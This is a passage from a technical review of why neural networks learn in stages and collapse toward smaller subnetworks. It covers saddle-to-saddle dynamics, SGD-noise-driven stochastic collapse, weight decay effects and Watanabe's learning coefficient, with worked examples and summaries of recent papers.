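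Such paths exist for any dataset, but training does not necessarily follow them. A random disturbance breaks all the relations at once. The network stays near the path only if one relation breaks much faster than the others.

### Directions and units

In a linear network, the data can make this happen. While the weights are small, the output is negligible, so the errors nearly equal the targets, and the weights along each mode grow exponentially at a rate equal to that mode's singular value. Let ε be the size of the random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues proved for this early phase that when the weights along the strongest mode reach order 1, the other weights are of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest distinct singular values.

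For singular values 3 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the remainder is about 0.05. Every neuron has turned towards the same mode, and the network is close to an invariant set of effective width one. But if s₂ were 90% of s₁, the remainder would be about 0.63, and the two modes would emerge almost together. Reducing the remainder to 0.05 would then require starting weights of around 10⁻¹³.

Quadratic units grow differently because their output depends on products of pairs of their own weights. Examples are units with activation z² and the heads of *linear self-attention*, a simplified attention layer that omits the usual normalisation, where each head multiplies its "key" weights by its "query" weights. Near zero, such units grow roughly like dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at about 0.04.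 Exponential growth would have kept the ratio between them constant, so the second would have reached 0.8.

With quadratic growth, a unit that starts slightly larger than the others becomes much larger than them. Zhang and colleagues derived the same behaviour for units with many weights under a symmetry condition on the data, with the other units still of order ε when one reaches order 1. The network is then near an invariant set with one active unit, and the process repeats with the remaining units.

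In the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues call the first case data-induced and find that it gives low-rank weights, while the second is initialisation-induced and gives sparse ones. Every neuron in a low-rank network can be active even though the effective width is one, so counting dead neurons would not show that the network is simple.

### Tests of the mechanism

Adding neurons to a linear network should have little effect on the delay if it comes from differences between directions, because the new neurons turn towards the same modes. If the delay comes from differences between units, adding units should shorten the plateaus, because the largest starting values are then closer together. If the starting values in the example above were 0.010 and 0.0099, the second unit would already be at 0.5 when the first reached 1. Zhang and colleagues found both effects in simulations,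 where width made little difference to linear networks and extra heads sped up linear self-attention.

They also varied the data, using three singular values that followed a power law, n^(−κ) for n = 1, 2, 3, rescaled to add up to 1. Lowering κ brought the values closer together and shortened the plateaus in both architectures. At κ = 0 all three were equal, and the linear network had only its initial plateau, after which the effective width jumped from zero to its full value. Linear self-attention still learned in stages, because its heads had different starting values.

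The plateaus gradually shortened as the scale of the random starting weights increased. At intermediate scales, the loss curve showed no clear steps, but the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

In the most informative test, Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large starting weights of low rank plus a small random disturbance, which put it near an invariant set but far from any saddle. The loss fell quickly with no initial plateau, then levelled off and continued to fall in steps. When the initial rank matched the number of modes in the target, the loss fell in one rapid drop. Stepwise learning therefore depends on whether the network starts near an invariant set with too few units for the task, and does not require small starting weights.

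The plateaus in these experiments changed as predicted with the distance to an identified set, which is strong evidence for the optimisation claim. The targets were artificial, but the same paper includes a test on pairs of MNIST digits, using linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons and starting weights of around one millionth. The second plateau was longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart. The singular value that controls it in the linear network is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for 3 and 5. Each time the loss fell suddenly, one more singular value of the first layer's weights grew, and the third stayed close to zero. The network had only two outputs, so at least in the linear case the target never required more than two modes.

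### Where the stages disappear

The theory holds only if training starts near an invariant set with fewer effective units than a perfect fit requires, and if the path away from each saddle stays near an invariant set with only a few more units.

Large, independent random weights do not meet the first requirement because they almost never lie near an invariant set of small effective width. The loss then usually falls smoothly. Networks that can fit any target with a single unit do not meet it either. For example, a linear network with one output leaves the saddle at zero and encounters no others.

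Two-layer tanh networks don't meet the second requirement. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so the weights at first grow much as they would in a linear network, and all the neurons line up along one direction. But their weights differ in length, and tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z). The two values are within about 1% of each other at z = 0.1, but they are 0.96 and 1.52 at z = 1. Neurons that were interchangeable when their weights were small therefore begin to compute different functions as they grow, and nothing keeps the network near effective width one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't go from saddle to saddle in general. In their simulations, the activation z·tanh(z), which is quadratic near zero, does produce the stages.

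They also leave open whether every saddle reached in training comes from a smaller network. If so, the network would be computing something simple at each plateau. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a plateau where this does not hold. It studies a "student" network with p quadratic units that learns from a "teacher" network with p\* units. The student has a very large number of inputs, sees each example once, and starts with weights of ordinary size in random directions.

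The student's units first adjust their lengths. The loss then stalls near a saddle, while the units are still almost perpendicular to each other and to the teacher's units. All p units are active and no smaller student could compute the same function, so the Jacobian has its typical rank there. The plateau exists because the student's units are not yet aligned with the teacher's. Each unit's overlap with the teacher then grows exponentially and independently of the others, and the unit with the largest initial overlap determines the escape time. Bocchi and colleagues found that extra units shorten the plateau only by a constant factor.

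The student then converges to the perfect solution closest to its starting weights. This solution computes the teacher's function, which needs only p\* units, but if p is larger than p\*, the student's weights generally spread the function over all p units.

### What is proved for deep networks

The saddles and invariant sets exist at any depth, but Zhang and colleagues analysed the growth of weights only in two-layer networks. In their simulations, deep linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks also learned in stages. They conjecture that the growth in each layer depends, as in two-layer networks, on whether a unit's output is linear or quadratic in its own weights. A theory of deeper networks would also have to explain which layer gains a unit at each step. With skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, a network may even start using whole layers later in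 training. In simulations of four-layer networks, skipping more layers made learning faster, because the weights in the skipped layers could stay near zero while the others grew.

In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) proved part of the mechanism for deep networks whose activations are powers of ReLU or of similar functions. They considered saddles where some hidden neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient flow that starts close enough to such a saddle stays nearby for a long time. During that time, these neurons' weights stay small but settle into a fixed direction, with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in a fixed proportion.

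In their experiments, training then left the saddle and approached another at which some neurons were still inactive. They could not prove this step, and they describe the full course of training in deep networks as an open problem. They also turned the idea into an algorithm that starts with one neuron per layer, trains, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, and trains again. The algorithm succeeded in their experiments, but this does not show that ordinary gradient descent builds up a network in the same way.

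Rawal and DeWeese proved how the first escape works in deep networks with smooth activations and a single output. The escape time depends mainly on the starting scale and on Γ, the length of the vector obtained by averaging the target times the input over the data. Doubling Γ halves the escape time if other conditions are comparable. After fitting one constant on MNIST images, they closely predicted escape times for other starting scales, other targets and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Two equally strong features in the target can cancel in the average that defines Γ. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated the features towards cancellation, the escape slowed by the predicted factor.

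Their theorem also limits what one can infer from the number of stages. When a network with a single output learns a target made of several nonlinear features, its overlaps with all of them grow together, in proportions set by the data, with no separate first escape for each. The network first learns a nearly linear function along one direction, which need not match any of the target's features.

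### From the order of learning to the final network

A network that learns in order of complexity can still end up complex. In the linear example, suppose that noise in the data adds a third mode to the target, with singular value 0.05. This mode starts at w(0) = 0.0001 and reaches half its final value at about t = 62. At t = 10 the network has learned the two real modes and almost none of the noise, so stopping then gives a network with an effective width close to two. By t = 100 it has learned nearly all of the noise too.

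If the target lacked the third mode, the network would end with only two modes, however long it trained. When many solutions fit the data equally well, the order of learning can decide which one the network reaches, because training stops changing the function once the fit is perfect.

*Diagonal linear networks* are the best-understood example. The network computes Σ kᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient kᵢ is the product of its own weights, one per layer. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved how training proceeds from start to finish in the limit of vanishingly small starting weights, for deep networks and for a broad class of two-layer ones. Each inactive coefficient accumulates a score based on its input's correlation with the remaining errors. The first coefficient whose score reaches its threshold becomes active. Training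 then refits all the active coefficients without letting any of them change sign, and the scores keep accumulating based on the new errors. Refitting can return a coefficient to zero, so the number of active coefficients does not always rise from one stage to the next.

The process ends at a perfect fit with the smallest weighted sum of absolute coefficients. For example, every pair of coefficients with 2k₁ + k₂ = 2 fits a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. In the standard two-layer network the thresholds are equal, and the first coefficient activates first because its input has twice the correlation with the target. Setting k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0 fits the example, so training ends with one active coefficient. Zhao and colleagues cite a result by Woodworth and co-authors that training from a very large initialisation minimises the sum of squared coefficients instead. Here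 that gives k₁ = 0.8 and k₂ = 0.4, so both coefficients are active.

Here, starting from small weights does change the final network, making it simpler. The proof relies on each coefficient having its own weights, which ordinary networks lack, and on one coefficient being enough to fit the data. In networks with three or more layers, the thresholds depend on the starting weights, so the preference among solutions depends partly on how the network happened to be initialised.

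### ReLU networks that never fit the data

Extra units normally help a network lower its training loss on noisy data, because a wide enough network can fit the noise. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that gradient flow can fail to fit the noise, however wide the network is. They use n training examples whose labels are a linear function β\*·x of d inputs plus random noise.

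A ReLU neuron is active only on the examples for which its weighted sum w·x is positive. When the network starts with small weights, its output is close to zero, so each neuron's incoming weights move along the average of target times input over the examples that activate it. The neuron's direction changes long before its size changes much. If there are many examples and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, this average points in nearly the same direction as β\*, whichever half of the inputs activates the neuron. Neurons with positive outgoing weights therefore turn towards β\*, and those with negative outgoing weights turn the opposite way.

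After this *early alignment*, all the neurons in a group are active on the same examples. They receive the same push, apart from a factor for the outgoing weight, and so they continue to act as a single neuron. The network ends up computing

f(x) = ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x)

where β₊ and β₋ are ordinary least-squares fits to the two halves of the data, split by the sign of β\*·x. If the two fits were equal, the function would be exactly linear, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. With many examples they are nearly equal.

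To fit the noise, the network would need neurons that switch on and off at many different places among the examples. It had this variety at its random start but lost it when the neurons aligned. Training stops at a local minimum with an effective width of two, even though other weight settings would fit every example. The theorem requires the number of examples, n, to exceed a threshold of order d³ log d, where d is the input dimension, so doubling d raises the threshold more than eightfold.

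Boursier and Flammarion used SGD to train a network with d = 5 and 10,000 hidden neurons until convergence. With few examples, the network fitted all of them, including their noise, and did much worse than least squares on new data. Beyond about 3,000 examples, it stopped fitting them all, and its error on new data fell close to the noise level, which is the best any method can achieve. The share of neurons whose cosine similarity with the least-squares direction was above 0.9, ignoring sign, rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000. A few unaligned neurons still grew to fit individual examples, so the trained network was only approximately a two-neuron network.

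This supports the simplicity claim more strongly than the linear examples do. Training ended near a subnetwork without early stopping, even though more complicated functions fitted the training data better. The explanation relies on ReLU neurons that are active on the same examples staying together, which is closely related to the invariant set of proportional neurons.

The proof also makes some artificial assumptions. No input may lie close to the boundary where β\*·x = 0, and each neuron's outgoing weight must start at least twice as large as its incoming weights. The main result still held in the experiment, which dropped both assumptions. Boursier and Flammarion report similar behaviour with a more complex target, with GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and with the Adam optimiser. The GeLU result is harder to explain, because the permanent loss of directions is specific to ReLU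 and its close variants. Other researchers have proposed that large training steps prevent a perfect fit by making such solutions unstable. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments the network still failed to fit the data at very small learning rates, so step size can't be the whole explanation there. They leave open which cause applies to large models that fail to fit their training data.

The same alignment need not lead to a small network when data are scarce. If there are no more examples than input dimensions and the input vectors are all perpendicular to one another, the number of directions towards which neurons can turn grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of examples. Boursier and co-authors had earlier proved that networks with at least about 2ⁿ neurons end training with an effective width of two. For networks with more than n neurons but far fewer than 2ⁿ, Boursier and Flammarion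 conjecture that the final effective width is fairly large and increases with n.

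## Whether gradient noise pulls training into smaller subnetworks

Gradient flow leaves a saddle from almost every starting point, but the noise of SGD may hold the weights there. Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and called it *stochastic collapse*, in which noise draws the weights into an invariant set even where the average gradient step leads away from it.

The proposal depends on how gradient noise behaves near an invariant set. The part of the noise that could move the weights off the set is zero on the set and, close to it, roughly proportional to the distance from it. The same is true of the average gradient, so both change the distance roughly in proportion to its current value.

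### Growth on average, shrinkage in a typical run

Suppose each training step multiplies the distance by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average distance over many runs grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind together multiplies the distance by only 0.9. After 100 steps, the average distance is about 130 times the starting distance, while the distance in a typical run has shrunk to about half a percent of its starting value. The average is high because of a few runs with unusually many 1.5 steps.

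The continuous version is *geometric Brownian motion*:

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB

Here θ is the distance from the invariant set, μ is the growth rate due to the average gradient, ζ is the size of the noise, and dB is a random increment with mean zero. Percentage changes add up on a logarithmic scale, so it helps to follow log θ. A rise by a fraction z and a fall by the same fraction together multiply the distance by 1 − z². This lowers the logarithm by about z², or z²/2 per step. In continuous time the loss is ζ²/2 per unit of time:

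d(log θ) = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dB

Over a long run the random term becomes small compared with the steady one, so the distance shrinks to zero if μ < ζ²/2. At a saddle or a maximum μ is positive, so the set attracts only if the noise is large enough that ζ² > 2μ. For SGD, ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. For example, if μ = 1 and ζ² = 0.4 at a learning rate of 0.01, collapse begins once the learning rate exceeds 0.05.

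Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on the double-well loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With noise of size ζθ, the long-run probability density is proportional to

|θ|^(2μ/ζ² − 2) · e^(−θ²/ζ²)

If the power of |θ| is −1 or lower, the area under this curve near zero is infinite, and all the probability collects at zero. This happens once ζ reaches √(2μ), which agrees with the logarithm argument. For μ = 1.5, the threshold is 1.73. In simulations with ζ = 0.1, the runs stayed close to the minima at ±1.22, and with ζ = 1 they spread out towards zero. With ζ = 2.5, they all converged to zero, the highest point between the two minima.

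The same paper gives a threshold for the collapse of a single neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, trained with fresh random errors added to its targets. If the activation has slope 1 at zero, both weights collapse to zero when half the learning rate times the variance of the errors exceeds the absolute value of the slope of the best-fit line through the data. A neuron that can improve the fit more therefore takes more noise to collapse.

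### Many directions at once

Neurons in practical networks have hundreds of weights, so two nearly identical neurons can differ in hundreds of directions. For this case, Chen and colleagues proved only a sufficient condition for collapse. A related condition in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) shows how hard the requirement is to meet.

Noise along the line that joins the weights to the set lowers the logarithm of the distance, as above. Noise at right angles to that line always increases the distance, by Pythagoras' theorem. The net effect is inward only if more than half of the variance that moves the weights off the set lies along the line. If the noise is equally strong in k directions, the logarithm of the distance changes at an average rate of

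μ + (k − 2)ζ²/2

For k = 1 this is the earlier formula. For k = 2 the noise has no net effect, and for k = 100 it drives the twins apart. Twin neurons therefore collapse only if the noise is concentrated in very few directions or if something else pulls them together. One candidate is *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step.

More noise does not always help, either. When Chen and colleagues simulated a network with two neurons, a higher learning rate made the neurons merge faster up to a critical value, beyond which they stopped merging.

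### Modes that a noisy student never learns

The clearest consequence for the final function is in the two-layer linear network, where gradient flow eventually learns every mode of the target. Chen and colleagues trained such a network with *label noise*, which means adding a fresh random error of standard deviation ζ to the targets at every step. They kept the simplifying assumptions of the noise-free analysis and also aligned the noise with the modes. The strength of each layer along a mode then follows the double-well equation, with the singular value s in place of μ and ηζ² in place of ζ², where η is the learning rate. The network never learns a mode if

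s < ηζ²/2

The earlier target has two real modes, s = 3 and s = 1, and a third mode of 0.05 that comes from errors in the data. Gradient flow learned nearly all of the third mode by t = 100. If ηζ² = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, and the third mode instead shrinks roughly like e^(−0.1t). The network still learns the real modes, but the noise lowers their long-run averages by 0.1, to 2.9 and 0.9.

Now suppose the learning rate falls tenfold at t = 200. The threshold drops to 0.01, so the third mode begins to grow at a rate of 0.08. But by then it is e²⁰ times smaller than at the start, and it needs 250 units of time to return to its original size. Each step now covers a tenth as much time, so the recovery takes 12.5 times as many steps as the decline did. Meanwhile, the real modes quickly lose most of their 0.1 shortfall. This could explain why it helps to keep the learning rate high long after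 the loss has levelled off.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 1,024 noisy training examples. The true function had only eight modes, so the other 56 modes in the data were pure error. Networks trained with more gradient noise did better on new data after the learning rate fell.

### Clusters of neurons in image networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in practical networks by training two convolutional networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 categories. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU's larger invariant sets could be harder to identify.

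They counted a neuron as vanishing if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in its layer. For the remaining neurons, they joined the incoming and outgoing weights into one list and computed a normalised distance between each pair of lists a and b:

2‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

The squared measure above is 0 for identical neurons and 2 for perpendicular ones, and random neurons with many weights are almost perpendicular. Two neurons counted as identical if they differed by less than 10%, but the paper describes this cut-off as applying to the plain distance in one place and to the squared measure in another. The squared version is less strict, because a cut-off of 0.1 lets two neurons of equal length differ by almost a third of that length. Even then, random neurons would almost never count as identical.

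In some layers the distance between nearly all pairs stayed close to 2, while in others large clusters formed with distances near 0. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, unlike the pairs in channels to infinity, whose outgoing weights are opposite. In VGG-16 the share of independent neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. These results are good evidence that training can bring many neurons close to a subnetwork, as the compression claim requires.

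Whether gradient noise is the cause is less certain. Four experiments bear on this:

| Change | Effect on independent neurons | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Usually fewer | More total weight decay |
| Later drop in learning rate | Fewer | More total weight decay |
| More wrong labels, drawn afresh for each batch | Fewer | Weaker average gradient |
| Different batch size | Irregular | Neither of these |

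In the second experiment, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by 10,000 steps, yet lowering the rate later gave higher final accuracy and fewer independent neurons. This result fits the account of the linear network well.

But all the runs used weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, and the momentum makes the effective learning rate about ten times larger. With these settings and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient from the loss shrinks about 150-fold in 10,000 steps and almost 500-million-fold in 40,000. A difference between two neurons that hardly affects the loss would shrink similarly. Weight decay could therefore produce much of the pattern without any pull from noise.

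Of the four tests, changing the batch size best isolates the effect of noise, because it leaves the average gradient and the weight decay unchanged. Halving the batch size should have the same effect on ζ² as doubling the learning rate, but the number of independent neurons changed irregularly. Chen and colleagues conjecture that sampling without replacement and the random changes they applied to the training images caused this. Repeating the learning-rate experiments without weight decay would separate the two explanations more directly.

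### Noise that fades as the network learns

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that noise makes much less difference. They studied online training, in which every batch consists of new examples, and assumed small steps, uncorrelated inputs, and layers that stay equally strong and aligned with the target's modes. Without label noise, SGD ends at the same solution as gradient flow. In their experiments, it also learned the modes in the same order, but more slowly. Both findings held approximately when the weights were not perfectly aligned or balanced.

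The difference is mainly in the source of the noise. Without label noise, only the network's own error produces noise. In a two-layer network, the variance of this noise along a mode is proportional to (s − w)²w², where w is the mode's current strength and s is its strength when fully learned. The variance is largest when the mode is half learned and zero when it is absent or complete. The label noise in Chen and colleagues' model does not fade as the fit improves.

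A single condition covers both cases. Consider a network with one mode, normally distributed inputs of variance 1, label noise of variance σ² and batch size B. Near zero, the average gradient makes each layer grow at rate s, and the squared size of the noise relative to the weight is (η/B)(2s² + σ²). By the logarithm argument, the mode collapses if

s < (η/2B)(2s² + σ²)

Without label noise, collapse requires a learning rate above B/s. But the curvature of the loss at the solution is 2s, so gradient descent is unstable there at learning rates above 1/s. Since B is at least 1, collapse would require steps too large for ordinary training. With label noise and a weak mode, the s² term is negligible and the condition for collapse becomes s < ησ²/(2B). This is Chen and colleagues' threshold, with σ²/B in place of ζ².

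For strong modes with label noise, both theories also imply that w keeps fluctuating around a value close to s, with a variance of about ησ²s/B. Corlouer and colleagues describe the long-run distribution as approximately *Boltzmann*, meaning that a state's probability falls exponentially as its loss rises. They derived this for small learning rates and a fixed s, where the collapse threshold is too low to matter. The modes in their main experiments had strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and all three belonged to the true function. The network trained on new examples at every step, so the data contained no fixed errors for it to learn.

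Sampling batches from a finite dataset can produce lasting gradient noise even without fresh label errors. Chen and colleagues' linear network could not fit all 1,024 noisy examples exactly, so some error always remained. Smaller batches improved its results much as label noise did. If a network is large enough to fit every example exactly, its errors shrink during training, so the noise from its batches shrinks too.

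In a network with more than two layers, the average gradient always outweighs the noise close enough to zero, provided all the layers are weak along the mode. Let a be the strength of each layer along a mode in a network with L layers. Near zero, both the average gradient and the noise are proportional to a^(L−1). Relative to a, the average growth is then proportional to a^(L−2), and the reduction in growth due to noise, which depends on the square of the relative noise, is proportional to a^(2L−4). In a four-layer network with a = 0.1, these powers are 0.01 and 0.0001. A single dead neuron in VGG-16 has only its own incoming and outgoing weights near zero, so the two-layer calculation describes it better.

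### One-way jumps between ranks

With weight decay, noise can simplify a deep linear network in a different way. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2024) studied networks of at least three layers with *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on the squared weights that acts as weight decay in plain SGD. The task was *matrix completion*, filling in the missing entries of a table. If the first row of a 2×2 table is 1 and 2, and the second row starts with 3, any number could fill the last entry, but only 6 gives the table rank one.

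The penalised loss has local minima of different ranks, and gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is too high. Wang and Jacot proved that SGD always has some chance of moving from there to the neighbourhood of a lower rank, and no chance of returning if the learning rate is small enough.

A drop in rank depends on an unlikely sequence of samples. SGD here picks one known entry at each step. If it happens to pick entries from the same r columns for long enough, the weights for all the other columns receive only weight decay and shrink almost to zero, so the rank is effectively r or less. SGD cannot then return to a higher rank because the fitting error moves a weak mode at a speed proportional to a^(L−1), while weight decay shrinks it at a speed proportional to a. With three layers, a = 0.001 and a decay rate of 0.1, these speeds are about one millionth and one ten-thousandth, respectively.

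The noise therefore only lets the network reach the smaller subnetwork, and weight decay keeps it there. This differs from stochastic collapse, where the noise itself pulls the network toward the subnetwork.

In an experiment on a 2×2 table with decay parameter 0.1 and learning rate 0.2, a three-layer network dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot started new runs from various points in this run, with both settings much lower. Only the runs that started after the drop recovered the missing entry. In another test, none of five three-layer networks dropped to a lower rank in the time allowed, while all five four-layer networks did.

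The proof gives little information about how soon a jump will happen. Its lower bound on the probability is (r/d)ᵀ, where d is the smaller dimension of the table and T is about 1/(decay rate × learning rate), up to logarithmic factors. With the settings of the first experiment, T is around 50 and the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the observed jump came far sooner than one would expect from the bound. In larger problems with ordinary settings, the guaranteed probability is negligible. The proof also assumes sampling with replacement, whereas most training runs go through the whole dataset before repeating an example. If training continues long enough, the preference for low rank reduces the rank to one even when the true table has a higher rank.

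### Training on data seen only once

Online training is the more relevant case for large language models because they see much of their training data only once or a few times. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared different amounts of SGD noise in online training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a collection of several million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10; ConvNext-T on ImageNet, a collection of photographs; and the language model GPT-2 small on C4, a large body of web text.

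When the networks saw the same examples repeatedly, smaller batches led to better solutions. When every example was new, larger batches and lower learning rates were better, ignoring the extra computation they require. Vyas and colleagues then equalised the noise partway through training. The noisy run's loss quickly "snapped" to that of the low-noise run, and networks trained with different amounts of noise learned similar functions. They concluded that SGD follows a noisy version of the "golden path" that gradient descent would take.

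This is evidence against the claim that gradient noise biases training toward simple functions. If noise had permanently removed units that the network needed, lowering the noise later should not have restored the loss so quickly. The evidence against collapse itself is weaker, because the tests compared losses and outputs, and we can't tell from those whether a network contains twins.

A theorem in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) shows that noise can matter a great deal in online training when the task changes. The paper analyses two ReLU neurons with two inputs and weight decay. The first task draws the neurons towards the same direction, and the second can be learned well only if they separate.

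Two ReLU neurons whose directions differ by a small angle δ are active for almost the same inputs. Only one of them is active for a fraction δ/π of inputs, and only these inputs push the neurons apart. All other inputs, together with weight decay, bring them closer on average. Gradient flow averages over every possible input, so the rare ones always contribute. In SGD they contribute only when sampled, and until then the angle shrinks, which makes them even rarer.

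With batch size b, learning rate η and decay rate λ, the expected number of separating inputs over all future batches is about bδ/(πλη). For b = 16, η = 0.001, λ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 0.1, so most runs never draw one. A simulation used the same b, η and λ and spent 400 units of time on the first task. On the second task, gradient flow separated the neurons after about 34 units, but none of the four SGD runs separated them.

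The theorem applies to a set of starting weights that has a probability of just over 1%, and the failure appears only when the first task lasts long enough relative to the learning rate. For a fixed length of the first task, SGD with small enough steps recovers as gradient flow does. The theorem does not contradict the golden-path experiments, in which the data came from the same source throughout. Here, too, weight decay is what brings the neurons together exponentially fast. The smaller network fails to learn the second task, with an error of at least 0.59, compared with less than 0.27 for the solution that gradient flow finds.

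### Measurements in larger models

Most large models are trained with an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Ramachandran and Sra derived conditions under which an invariant set would also trap these optimisers. They tested the conditions in a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained with AdamW on *modular arithmetic*, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. For pairs of units in the feed-forward layers, the trapping condition held at 50% to 62% of the checkpoints they examined. Sudden instabilities also repeatedly interrupted training and restarted the process.

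The condition includes the inward pull of weight decay, so these figures do not isolate the effect of noise. For their larger networks, Ramachandran and Sra tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices instead of counting identical neurons. A falling rank is weaker evidence of stochastic collapse, because gradient flow can also produce low-rank weights.

Some training methods add noise that can make identical neurons diverge. *Dropout*, for example, switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, so one neuron in an identical pair can receive an update while the other does not. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes this as a way for deliberately copied neurons to become different again. Its experiments test whether the copies persist, but they don't test whether noise creates copies.

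No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted vanishing or identical neurons in a large language model and tested whether their number depends on gradient noise. Ramachandran and Sra leave large-scale measurements to future work. The most direct evidence of neuron collapse in practical networks still comes from the 2023 experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

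## Degenerate solutions occupy more volume: the learning coefficient and its measurement

Training may also end near singular configurations because more low-loss weight settings surround them. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, makes this idea precise without modeling how training reaches those weights.

### Counting the good weights

Let w\* be a minimum of the *population loss*, the average loss over all the examples the data source could produce. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. With one weight and an excess loss of w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε. If the excess loss is instead w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 10⁻⁸, the second interval is a hundred times longer than the first.

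Watanabe proved that, as ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number m is its *multiplicity*. When λ is lower, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance ε decreases, so more good weights remain. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the law to one solution at a time and interprets λ in bits. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights takes λ more bits. This is why λ also comes up in work on compression.

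If each weight contributes its own term to the loss, the terms' contributions to λ add, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A sum of d squared terms, one per weight, gives λ = d/2. This is the value for a *regular* model, where different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive-definite.

When weights multiply each other, the contributions no longer add. For an excess loss of w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1, the region where the loss is below ε has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). So λ = ½, and the extra logarithm makes m = 2. For a product of powers w₁^(2k₁)·w₂^(2k₂)···, λ is the smallest 1/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of weights that share that value.

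| Excess loss | λ | m | Half the number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

Most losses are neither sums nor products of this kind. Watanabe's proof uses a theorem of Hironaka, which says that a change of coordinates can locally turn any analytic function into a product of powers. If the loss becomes a product of powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ) and the new coordinates stretch volumes by factors uⱼ^hⱼ, then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). In polar coordinates, for example, w₁² + w₂² is r² and the area element has one factor of r, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table.

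Curvature affects only the constant c. An excess loss of 0.0001w² is very flat but still has λ = ½, and the interval where it stays below ε is longer than that of w⁴ until ε drops below 10⁻⁸. So a lower λ guarantees more volume only when ε is small enough, and how small depends on the network. Unlike curvature-based measures of flatness, λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove, so rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can't alter it.

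### What spare neurons do to λ

The earlier network, v₁ tanh(u₁x) + v₂ tanh(u₂x), has four weights. If the target needs both neurons, every perfect fit is an ordinary quadratic minimum, and λ is half the number of weights, or 2. If the target is a single neuron a·tanh(bx), one of the network's neurons is redundant, and λ depends on how the weights make it redundant.

| Perfect fit | Rank of the Jacobian | λ | m |
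|---|---|---|---|
| Target needs both neurons | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One weight of the second neuron is zero | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Both weights of the second neuron are zero | 2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Twins, u₁ = u₂ = b, both v's non-zero | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |

The second row assumes typical values of the other weight. In the third row, the second neuron contributes roughly u₂v₂x to the output, so the excess loss contains (u₂v₂)², which adds ½ to the learning coefficient. For the twins, the total outgoing weight and the average incoming weight add ½ each. The gap between the incoming weights changes the output only at second order, so it enters the loss as a fourth power and adds ¼. The way the outgoing weight is split between the twins adds nothing. The twins are therefore more degenerate than the dead neuron, even though the Jacobian has rank 2 in both cases.

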